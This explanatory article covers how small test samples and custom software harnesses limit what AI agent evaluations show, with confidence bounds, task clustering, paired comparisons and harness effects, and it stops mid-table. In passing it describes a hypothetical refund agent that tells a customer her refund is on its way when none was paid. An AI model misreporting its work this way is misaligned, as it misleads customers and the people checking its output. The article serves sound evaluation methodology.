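# Small-sample and custom-harness results in AI capability research, and why they do not establish real-world reliability

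## What is being claimed when an AI system is said to be able to do something?

AI capability research studies what existing artificial intelligence systems can do, such as whether a program can fix faulty software, answer a medical question, or run a small shop. Researchers mainly do this by giving a system a problem and checking what it produces. Long problems can be expensive to run, and someone has to read through what happened, so testers often use only a few problems or a single attempt. A result based on few problems or few attempts is called a small-sample result. Many testers also build or adapt software around the AI for a particular test, and a result that depends on this software is called a custom-harness result. Many results are both small-sample and custom-harness.

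Capability results usually reach the public as a short claim that the system can do X. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) observe that talk of capabilities is widespread in machine learning, but hardly anyone has asked what it means for a model to have one. The claim might mean that the system did X once, that it does X at some known rate, or that a business could give it the job. A single well-documented success establishes the first of these but provides almost no evidence about whether anyone should give the system the job.

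### One refund request

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether an AI system can handle refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her $40 back.

The core of the system is the model, in this case a large language model. It is a mathematical function that takes text, split into fragments, and returns a score for every fragment that might come next. Ordinary code then picks a fragment, adds it to the text and calls the function again, repeating this until the reply is complete. This process alone cannot open the shop's order records or move money.

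The harness is the software around the model, which many writers call a scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness's work into six jobs: turning outside signals into something the model can use, choosing what goes into the model's input, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing records, and checking for errors.

In outline, the harness in the kettle example first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives at that moment: the shop's instructions, its refund policy, the customer's message, and a description of the available tools, such as those for looking up an order and paying a refund. The model returns a line of text that names the look-up tool and the order number. This line is only a proposal until the harness acts on it. The harness checks that the line has the right form, queries the order records,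 and adds the result (one kettle, $40, delivered six days ago) to the context. Then it calls the model again.

This time the model's text names the refund tool. The harness may compare the amount with a limit and send anything larger to a member of staff. It passes the request to the payment service, which doesn't respond. Trying again may pay the customer twice, for a total of $80, if the first payment went through, but not trying again may leave her with nothing. Whoever wrote the harness decided whether it retries, and the model may never receive any sign of this. The loop stops when the model produces a closing message with no tool request or the harness reaches its limit on steps.

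A model and a harness that act together over several steps to complete a task make up an agent.

To test the agent, the shop needs a task, which is one problem with a success criterion. Here, the task specifies a customer, an order, a policy, and a rule for what counts as resolved. Each attempt at the task is a run. Two runs of the same task can go differently because the code that picks fragments usually has some randomness. A grader, which can be code, a person, or another model with a list of criteria, then scores the run.

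*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, outlines a refund test much like this one, with several graders. Code checks that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, and that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. A second model judges whether the reply showed empathy and was based on the actual policy. The exchange is limited to ten turns. The guide also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of things afterwards. A grader that checks only the agent's message would pass an agent that wrote "your refund is on its way" even if the payments ledger held no refund.

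The score depends on the whole test setup, not just the model. If the turn limit is cut from ten to four, an agent running the same model may fail. If the harness leaves out the refund tool, the agent will certainly fail. If the grader checks the agent's message instead of the ledger, some failures will count as passes. In many such tests another model plays the customer, and a patient simulated customer can also raise the score. Anthropic therefore treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the model and harness working together, and Guo and colleagues attribute performance to the pairing.

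Harding and Sharadin call the boundary of a model largely a convention. They count only the mathematical function as the model, and treat even the code that picks text fragments as one of the test conditions. But they allow that anything testers hold fixed across every test could sensibly count as part of the model, and that very elaborate software around a model may amount to a new model.

Testers usually try to bring out the best performance a model can give, through their choices of prompt, tools, budget, settings, number of attempts and human help. This is called elicitation. It matters because a model may fail because of the test conditions, even if it has the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He gets some wrong in a badly lit room, but he hasn't lost the ability. Likewise, a language model that fails with one wording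 of its instructions may succeed with another, even though the model hasn't changed.

### From "it did this" to "it can be relied on for this"

If the agent gets the kettle right, the shop can claim that the system has done this at least once, under stated conditions. One run is enough to support this existence claim, provided that the grader was right and the shop discloses any help its staff gave during the run.

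But one success is weaker evidence of an ability than it seems. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that picks every fragment of its reply at random. With enough luck it would produce any correct reply, but nobody would say it was able to do anything. A more likely problem for the shop is an agent that refunds everyone who asks, which would also pass the kettle task. To detect such cases, Harding and Sharadin propose varying the task. The decision should change when a relevant fact does, for example if the kettle arrived fourteen months ago and the policy allows thirty days, but not when only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the customer's phrasing. An agent that refunds everyone would fail when the date changed, because it would still give the refund.

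"It does this" is a claim about a rate, for instance that the agent resolves nine in ten refund requests. It needs an extra premise about the requests, because a rate is always a rate over some population of tasks. The shop has to say whether that population is all requests, only those under $100, or only those in English, for example. It also has to pick test requests that represent that population. Ten requests that an engineer made up won't do, and neither will ten that the engineer used while fixing the harness.

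The runs must also be independent. Anthropic warns that leftover files or shared memory limits can make runs affect one another, in which case ten runs provide less evidence than ten independent ones would. The setup must also stay the same throughout. If someone improves the prompt after the sixth task, the success rate no longer describes a single agent. Even when these conditions are met, how precisely ten tasks can estimate the rate is a separate statistical question.

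"It can be relied on for this" is a deployment claim. It means that the agent will work acceptably for the shop's real customers under real conditions. The claim assumes that the measured success rate is correct, and also that the live requests resemble the tested ones, that the live agent is the one tested, with the same harness, tools and limits, and that someone has decided which failures the shop can tolerate. At a 90% success rate, an agent handling 2,000 requests a month will fail on about 200. The shop may be happy with that if a member of staff takes over each time, but it will switch the agent off if the failures send money to strangers.

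What it means to say that an AI system can do a task also depends on whether a person supervises it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to draft testing guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. It points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may work well alongside a human but be inadequate on its own. The comment also cites a standard engineering definition of reliability, the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A success rate covers only part of that, since it leaves out whether the agent is consistent, robust and predictable, and how bad its failures are.

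A claim that a model can do a task in a particular deployment can be true even when a broader claim about its ability is false. Harding and Sharadin note that a model that has only memorised its answers lacks the general ability, but has a usable one in a setting where no new questions come up. For example, a shop that sells one kettle under a policy that never changes might safely use an agent that would be useless at any other shop.

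### What the test measures, and where else the result holds

Psychologists have worried about what can be inferred from test results for much longer than AI researchers have, and two of their terms are common in this subject. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other tasks, users, settings and times.

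*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Suppose a system answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That score is a measurement. Inferring that the system would also do well on linear algebra questions from a textbook is a fairly short step, and anybody can check it by setting the questions. Inferring that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert requires more evidence, because expert reasoning is a construct, an abstract quality that testers can measure only indirectly, and it includes things such as common sense and adaptability that Olympiad problems hardly test.

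For the refund agent, the shop can measure the share of test requests that end with the right ledger entry, but "good judgement with customers" is a construct that it has to infer from such measurements. If every customer in the test deserves a refund, the test has poor construct validity for judgement, because it measures only whether the agent grants refunds. External validity can fail even when the tasks and graders are sound. The simulated customers may each write one clear complaint, while real customers mention two orders at once, attach a photograph and change their minds halfway. The shop may also change its refund policy after the test.

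It follows that nobody can call a test valid without saying what it is valid for. Salaudeen and colleagues take this from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who argued in 1955 that researchers validate an inference drawn from a test, never the test itself. Ten refund tasks may be enough to catch a bug before release but useless for choosing between two suppliers. Running them again doesn't fix this because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of the ability in question. It advises authors to state the interpretation they intend, the population, how they ran the test and what decision the score is for. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, written for policymakers, reduces the same idea to three questions: what is the claim, what did the testers test, and what evidence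 connects the two?

### The best a system can do, and what it usually does

Two honest testers can still give the same agent very different scores if one measures its best performance and the other its average performance. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, separates average performance from the upper bound, which is what an agent can accomplish with enough resources and with help getting past incidental obstacles. Suppose the refund agent has to use a supplier's website and meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that sites use to keep programs out. A tester measuring the upper bound has a person solve the puzzle so the run can continue, since the puzzle has nothing to do with refunds. A tester measuring average performance leaves the agent stuck, because nobody will be there to help when the deployed agent meets the same puzzle.

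Risk assessors generally need the upper bound. The shop's fraud team, for example, might want to know whether somebody else's agent could talk the shop into refunds for goods that nobody bought. A 2% success rate would not reassure them. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance, fifty attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success, and a fraudster can also improve the prompt between attempts and step in wherever the agent gets stuck. Kapoor and colleagues add that what works today only under favourable conditions may soon be widespread, and institutions need the warning before then. Some risk assessments also need the worst case, which is a different measurement.

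A buyer needs to know how a system will perform on an ordinary day with the harness, budget and staff the buyer will actually have. The best of twenty attempts, picked out by an expert, doesn't show that if each customer gets only one. A researcher who compares models cares less about how high the scores are than about whether the difference between them comes from the models. That is a reason to give every model the same tasks, budget and harness, although the comparison is still somewhat unfair if the harness happens to suit one model better. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST expects developers, deployers, outside evaluators and procurement staff all to use the same kind of test, but acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. Much confusion starts when one of these groups reads a number produced for another.

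Small tests and custom harnesses can make an agent look better or worse than it is. An agent that handles refunds looks better if it had a lucky run, if the engineer tuned the harness on the same requests used in the test, or if the grader accepts the agent's closing message without checking whether it is true. It looks worse if the refund tool requires a date format that the instructions never mention, if the grader rejects "$40" because the answer key has "40.00", or if the step limit ends the run just before the payment. These last three problems are common enough that Anthropic advises testers to suspect the task first when a leading model fails it on every one of many runs.

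A success that survives checking establishes an existence claim, however small the test, but a failure does not establish that the system can't do the task. To support that conclusion, testers would have to try many prompts, harnesses and budgets and fail with all of them, and even then someone might later find a combination that works.

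## How much can a few tasks or a few runs tell us?

Suppose the shop's refund agent handles all three of its test requests correctly. It scores 100%, but an agent that succeeds only half the time would also get that score about one time in eight. Before relying on the score, the shop should ask how low the agent's real success rate could be if the result was partly luck.

If the agent succeeds at rate p and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in n runs is p^n. An agent with a 37% success rate would succeed in three out of three runs about 5% of the time, since 0.37^3 is about 0.05, and an agent with a lower rate would do so less often. By convention, a chance below 5% is small enough to rule out those lower rates, and statisticians call 37% the 95% lower confidence bound. For n successes in n runs, the bound is 0.05^(1/n).

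| Successes without a failure | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

An agent that succeeds in three out of three runs may still fail most of the time, and one that succeeds in twenty out of twenty may fail on one request in seven. Showing a 99% success rate at 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a failure, or 473 if one run fails. Showing a 99.9% success rate takes about ten times as many. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying control software that learned by trial and error, does the same calculation at 90% confidence and finds that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate of no more than 5%. At 95% confidence, it would take 59.

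The same formula applies to failures. An agent that fails all ten runs could still have a success rate as high as 26%, so a short string of failures is also weak evidence.

The 95% means that a tester who calculates such bounds in test after test will set them too high at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this agent's rate has a 95% probability of being above 37%, because that probability also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Someone who started out thinking every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would be 95% sure, after three successes, that the rate was above 47%.

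### The margin around an imperfect score

Most agents fail some of their tasks, so testers usually report a score with a plus-or-minus margin. The margin is based on the standard error, which is roughly how far the score would typically move if somebody repeated the test with new tasks. For n independent pass-or-fail results, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the fraction passed. With 50 tasks and a score near 50%, this is 7.1 percentage points. A 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 14 points, so a score of 50% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 36% to 64%. With 500 tasks the margin is 4.4 points, and halving it again would take four times as many tasks.

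Survey researchers have used this formula for decades, but AI developers mostly published scores without a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, described the industry's habit of bolding the highest score without testing whether the lead was more than noise. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, proposed treating a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions and printing the standard error under every score. The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, which says the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve.

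The formula is unreliable when there are only a few results. If an agent passes three tasks out of three, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. If it passes 19 out of 20, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. The formula fails partly because the tester has to estimate the variability from the same few results, and partly because it assumes a symmetric bell curve, while the distribution of possible scores is lopsided near 0 or 100%.

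Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true success rates they had set, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal "95%" intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the same results, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval did well, as did a simple Bayesian interval that starts with every rate equally likely. For 19 successes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%, and for three out of three, from 44% to 100%.

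Miller's disagreement with Bowyer and colleagues is smaller than it may seem. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal formula for tests with thousands of questions, and it is already decent with 50 questions when the score is near 50%. Its errors are serious with twenty tasks, or when scores are close to 0 or 100%. Bowyer and colleagues still make a persuasive practical case for the better intervals, since these take a line or two of code and nobody can say in advance how many questions the normal formula needs.

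### New tasks or more runs?

Rerunning the same ten tasks often takes much less effort than writing new ones. A tester who runs each of ten tasks a hundred times gets a thousand results, but they provide far less evidence about performance on other tasks than one result on each of a thousand tasks would.

A score varies for two reasons. Tasks differ in difficulty, so another set of tasks would give another score. Runs of the same task also differ, so the same tasks would give another score on another day. With T tasks drawn independently and K runs of each,

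variance of the mean score = (between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / T

and the standard error is the square root of this. The between-task variance is the variance of the tasks' true success rates. The within-task variance is the average over tasks of p(1−p), where p is the task's own success rate. Adding runs shrinks only the second term, but adding tasks shrinks both.

Suppose half of all refund requests are easy, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time on those and 30% of the time on the rest. Its overall success rate is 60%. Every task's rate is 30 points from that average, so the between-task variance is 0.3², or 0.09. The within-task variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15.

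| Tasks (T) | Runs per task (K) | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.5 points |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 11.0 points |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 points |

A thousand runs spread over ten tasks give a standard error about twice as large as a hundred runs spread over a hundred tasks. With only ten tasks, the standard error can't fall below 9.5 points however many runs the tester adds, because the tasks drawn might not be representative. About one time in six, at least seven of the ten will be easy. If exactly seven are easy, the score will settle near 72% as runs are added, even though the agent's real rate is 60%.

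Counting repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks makes the margin of error far too small. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and ran each task 20 times. The average score was 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but counting the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points. More runs per task make the mistake worse, because the incorrect figure keeps shrinking while the correct one levels off.

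The share of variation that comes from differences between tasks depends on the test. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so only 35 gave mixed results. The first four runs of each task produced 103 successes out of 512, and the other four produced 97. The estimated run-to-run standard deviation of a four-run score was only 1 percentage point. The agent's success rate on the wider population of coding tasks is less certain. Putting the paper's figures into the formula above gives a standard error of about 3 points, nearly all of it from the choice of tasks.

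*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, describes one model whose scores on repeated runs of a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, although the software started in the same state each time. The paper highlights this case as striking, so it isn't typical, but anyone who had seen only one of those runs would have badly misjudged the agent.

Testers can't eliminate this variation by switching off the randomness in how the model picks its text. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. They tested three models, each with two harnesses and two randomness settings, one of which should make the model always pick the likeliest next fragment of text. In every combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by between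 2.2 and 6.0 points. Even at that setting, rounding errors and the way servers group requests cause small differences, which can grow. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 fragments and then chose slightly different words. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

Whether repeated runs are enough depends on what the tester wants to know. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate two quantities that people often report as one: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. If the shop only receives the ten requests in its test, it needs benchmark accuracy,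 and a hundred runs of each request would measure that to within a couple of points. If it wants to know about other requests, it needs generalized accuracy, and the 9.6 points in the table apply.

The same data can support a narrow interval and a much less certain general claim. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a set of 26 physics engineering tasks, includes three complete runs of one agent. Resampling the runs with the tasks held fixed gives a 95% interval from 0.305 to 0.326 for the agent's average score, so its average on those 26 tasks is quite stable. The interval doesn't measure how the agent would do on other tasks. The researchers did a separate analysis in which they resampled the tasks as well.

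A NIST paper recommends estimating the two kinds of variation together with a generalized linear mixed model. This regression estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and here it treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. The paper applies the method to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. When its assumptions held, the method gave narrower valid intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did. It relies on more assumptions that could be wrong, but offers some ways to check them.

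The method also shows differences that average scores don't. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each. The models were more consistent when repeating a table question than when repeating a logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to the next. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore favour new questions when testing tables, and can gain more from repeating questions when testing logic.

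### Tasks that come in families

Both terms in the formula shrink as T grows only if the tasks are independent draws, and often they aren't. Ten refund requests about the same cracked kettle, with different names and dates, will probably all succeed or all fail. Statisticians call such groups clusters.

Survey researchers measure how much clustering reduces a sample's precision with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, for clusters of m tasks each. The correlation ρ is 0 if tasks in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always give the same result. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tasks. With ρ = 1, ten clusters of ten tasks provide only as much information as ten independent tasks.

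*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests this on a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary margin of error was the same width in both cases, so with ten templates the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

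Software tasks from the same project are less alike than variants of one template. Qiu estimates that 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 picked at random. The effect of clustering can therefore range from moderate to severe, and testers have to measure it in their own kind of task.

Miller recommended clustered standard errors, which account for correlation within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But the correction works only with a reasonable number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also give intervals that are too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked at every sample size they tried. In Qiu's most extreme case, all 40 tasks came from a single project.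 Resampling whole projects then produced intervals that never contained the right answer, because there was only one project to resample. Qiu's solution is to estimate the correlation from earlier results on the same benchmark. The published results of ten other agents were enough to predict the extra spread for a typical new agent fairly well.

Many papers still don't account for clustering. *LEAF* (2026), a robotics test, has 120 task instances, made up of three variants each of 40 tasks. It reports Wilson intervals based on all 120 and acknowledges that these don't account for the dependence between variants. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 2, and the 120 instances would provide as much information as 60 independent ones.

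### Is one system better than another?

Comparing two systems takes more data than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose two agents each attempt a different set of 50 tasks and both score near 50%. Each score has a standard error of 7.1 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(7.1² + 7.1²), or about 10 points. The observed gap would have to be about 20 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

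Even a real gap of 20 points would pass that test only half the time, because the observed gap would fall below 20 as often as above it. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a probability called statistical power. Reaching 80% requires a real gap of 2.8 standard errors, the original 1.96 plus another 0.84. The smallest gap that can be reliably detected is therefore 28 points with 50 tasks each, and about 9 points with 500 tasks each.

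Testers can compare two agents more precisely by giving both the same tasks. Say agents A and B each attempt the same 50 requests, and A solves 30 while B solves 24. Both solve 22 of them and both fail on 18. Of the other ten, A alone solves eight and B alone solves two. Treating the results as two separate samples gives the 12-point gap a standard error of 9.9 points, while a paired comparison, which uses the difference on each request, gives 6.1 points. Pairing helps because a hard request tends to lower both scores, so it doesn't affect the gap much.

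The normal formula makes this result borderline significant, but an exact calculation gives weaker evidence of a difference. If the agents were equally good, each of the ten requests would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split of 8–2 or more uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Fifty tasks is still a small sample, even when both agents attempt the same ones.

The same coin-toss argument applies to leaderboards. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on customer-records software, Gemini 3.8 Flash finished ahead of Claude Opus 5 by five tasks out of 555. The evidence for a real lead would be strongest if the two models differed on only those five tasks. Five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, so even then the lead would not be significant at the 5% level. *CRM-Agent-Bench* sensibly included two more rounds to see whether the order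 held.

Miller turned this reasoning into a formula for planning a test. In one example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models with 80% power takes about 969 questions, assuming their results on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no run-to-run noise. Many specialised agent tests have fewer than a hundred tasks, which is too few to reliably detect a difference of that size.

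Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful when the two agents find the same tasks hard. In a paired comparison, the between-task term is the variance of the difference between the agents' success rates. If they find the same tasks hard, that term is small, and most of the remaining noise comes from the runs, which repetition does reduce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared large numbers of model pairs and found that the noise from runs is usually larger than the between-task term. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap between two models scoring around 50% has to reach 11 points to be significant if the tester compares single runs without pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

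Repeating the same tasks still can't replace adding new ones for estimating how often an agent succeeds, but it can help a great deal in determining which of two similar agents is better. A company that wants to know whether changing one line of its agent's prompt helped may do well to run its existing tasks many more times.

Smaller improvements take more runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical run-to-run noise on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a tester needs about nine runs of the full set per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. They conclude that many published gains of 2 or 3 points, each based on a single run, may be noise. Their calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so a gain detected this way applies to that benchmark but not necessarily to other software work.

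### Tasks that could never have been in the sample

All of these intervals assume that the tasks are a random sample from the population of interest, but most AI tests use the tasks that testers could collect, fit into their software and grade. The larger population of questions that Miller calls hypothetical is a useful fiction.

Suppose an engineer at the shop writes 299 refund requests in one style, and the agent handles every one. The lower bound on its success rate is 99%, but only for requests in that style. If a third of real customers send a photograph with no explanation, the agent could fail on all of those requests, which would put its true success rate below 70%. Writing 3,000 more requests in the same style would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

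Qiu's software tasks show the same problem in real data. Only three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified have at least 40 tasks, so a draw that takes all 40 from a single project can never include tasks from the other nine. Qiu notes that no weighting of the sample can then give an unbiased estimate for the full set. Milletarì and Kundu write that "more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix". If the shop knows how its live requests divide into types, it can reweight its test results to match, but only for types that were in the test.

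The intervals also stop being valid if the testers tried twenty setups and reported only the best one.

### When a few cases are enough

A handful of tasks, rather than hundreds, can be enough to show that a new system is better if it does something earlier ones almost never managed. Suppose the shop knows from long experience that its old agent resolved a certain kind of dispute 10% of the time, and the new agent resolves three out of three. The old agent would do that one time in a thousand, so the shop can be confident that the new one is an improvement. Even without a record for the old agent, a small comparison can be convincing if one agent succeeds on every task and the other fails on every task. With four tasks each, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for very small samples, gives a p-value of about 3%. With three tasks each, it gives 10%.

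Bjarnason and colleagues similarly concede that a single run may be enough to detect a 10-point improvement. But their single run covers 500 tasks, so this may justify skipping repeat runs but doesn't justify using few tasks.

The argument works when the claim is about a large difference, the baseline is well known or measured under the same conditions, and the tester chose the cases before seeing the results. It can't be used to estimate how often the new agent succeeds. If the agent gets three out of three disputes right, the lower bound on its success rate is still only 37%, so it may get most disputes wrong even though it is almost certainly better than the old agent.

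A large effect observed in a small test may also be much larger than the real one. In the earlier comparison, with 50 different tasks for each agent, the observed gap has to reach about 20 points to be significant. If the real gap is 10 points, that will happen in about one test in six, and each time the observed gap will be at least twice the real one. If researchers publish mainly their significant results, most of the large effects that readers see from small tests will shrink when somebody repeats the tests with more tasks.

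A few cases are most useful for showing that an agent isn't good enough. Suppose the shop requires a 99% success rate and the agent fails two of its first ten requests. An agent that met the requirement would fail two or more of ten requests less than 1% of the time, so the shop can stop testing and fix the agent. To show that the fixed agent does meet the requirement, the shop will need at least 299 new requests.

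## How much of a score comes from the harness?

Suppose the shop has tested its refund agent on a thousand requests and knows the success rate to within about three points. A second shop runs the same model on the same requests in its own harness and gets a success rate ten points higher. Testing more requests would make both scores more precise, but it wouldn't show how much of either score comes from the model.

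To measure how much of a score comes from the harness, researchers have to change either the harness or the model while keeping the other fixed. They published many such comparisons in 2026. Changing the harness moved the success rate by less than one point in some comparisons and by more than thirty in others.

### How a harness changes the result

Long tasks produce more text than a model can use well, so the harness has to choose what goes into the context at each step. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a harness that kept every earlier step in the context with one that summarised older steps and brought back the five most relevant. With the first, the model often found a plausible fix for a software problem, then lost track of what it had learned or ran out of steps. For GPT-5.4, the second harness halved the number of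 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and raised the score from 55% to 58.5%. The second harness also had simpler tools and retried failed calls, so these gains can't be attributed to its handling of context alone. Summarising can also do harm. If a summary omits the kettle's delivery date, the refund agent can no longer apply the thirty-day rule.

Tool design matters because models make characteristic mistakes with particular tools. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five current models in four harnesses on three sets of tasks. In the OpenHands harness, Kimi K3 kept calling the file-editing tool without the text to insert. OpenHands stops a run when an agent repeats the same failing action. It stopped 55 runs this way, 48 of them because of the missing text, and almost all of them scored zero. Kimi K3 avoided the mistake in another harness,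 openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

An agent can recover from an error only if it can tell that the error happened. On a task that involved moving a text box in an image, Kimi K3 made the same mistake in two harnesses by issuing a command that left the image editor waiting for input that never came. In PI, a minimal harness with no default time limit on commands, the command never returned, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output file. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported the timeout to the model. The model worked out the cause, found that the editor had already saved the image, checked the image and passed the task in 11 minutes. The PI run therefore provides no evidence that Kimi K3 can't recover from such a mistake.

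Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, searched the logs of agents on three benchmarks and found that runs in which the agent corrected an error were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and errors may be easier to correct on easier tasks.

They found a similar correlation for self-checking, and there is also experimental evidence. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, built a harness for small models that run on a laptop. When the model reports that it has finished, the harness runs checks on the files and rejects the report if they fail. Switching off most of these checks lowered the average score by 0.15 out of 1 on 18 held-out tasks (95% interval 0.06 to 0.25). Putting the same instructions in the prompt did not make up the difference.

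Telling the model to re-check its work seems to do much less. openJiuwen reminds the agent to re-check every requirement before it finishes, and this reminder appeared in 54 of Kimi K3's 63 runs on one benchmark. Li, Zhou and colleagues read some pairs of runs closely and found none in which the reminder decided the outcome. On one task, the agent had to design a simulated games console whose picture matched a reference exactly. It compared its output at one moment with its own model's output at a different moment, found no mismatch, and declared success. When reminded to re-check, it repeated the faulty comparison, and the grader found 123 wrong pixels.

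Limits on steps and time determine when an unfinished run counts as a failure. Some models also hit a cap on output length in a single turn. PI then ends the run, while openJiuwen asks the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them then scored above zero. Hitting a limit doesn't always cause a failure, though. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 minutes per software task and graded whatever they had written by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of 642 tasks, but 65 of those attempts still passed.

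The computer the agent works on also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment with one Claude model, one harness and one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which agents carry out by typing commands. The six setups differed only in how much memory and processing power each task could use. In the strictest setup, the system killed any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended amount, even for a moment. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

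Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but success rates stayed within the noise because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6. Agents could now use approaches that the tighter limits had ruled out. The limit also affects which models pass. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard software, which runs out of memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory.

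The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.5 points. Anthropic concludes that readers should be sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Infrastructure problems can also prevent tests from running at all. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for this reason when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini.

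### Splitting the score into parts

A factorial design, which runs every model with every harness, makes it possible to separate the effects. The variance of the scores in such a grid has three parts:

variance of the scores = model variance + harness variance + interaction variance

The model variance is the variance of the models' average scores across all harnesses, and the harness variance is the variance of the harnesses' average scores across all models. The interaction is the remaining variance, which is above zero when a harness helps some models more than others. A new harness that adds ten points to every model's score leaves the interaction at zero and the ranking unchanged, but one that adds fifteen points to one model and five to another may change the ranking.

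In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of three models and three harnesses twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had no compression, retries or checks. The improved one added compression, simpler tools, clearer error messages and retries. The full one also checked each step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

| Percentage of tasks solved | Minimal | Improved | Full |
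|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
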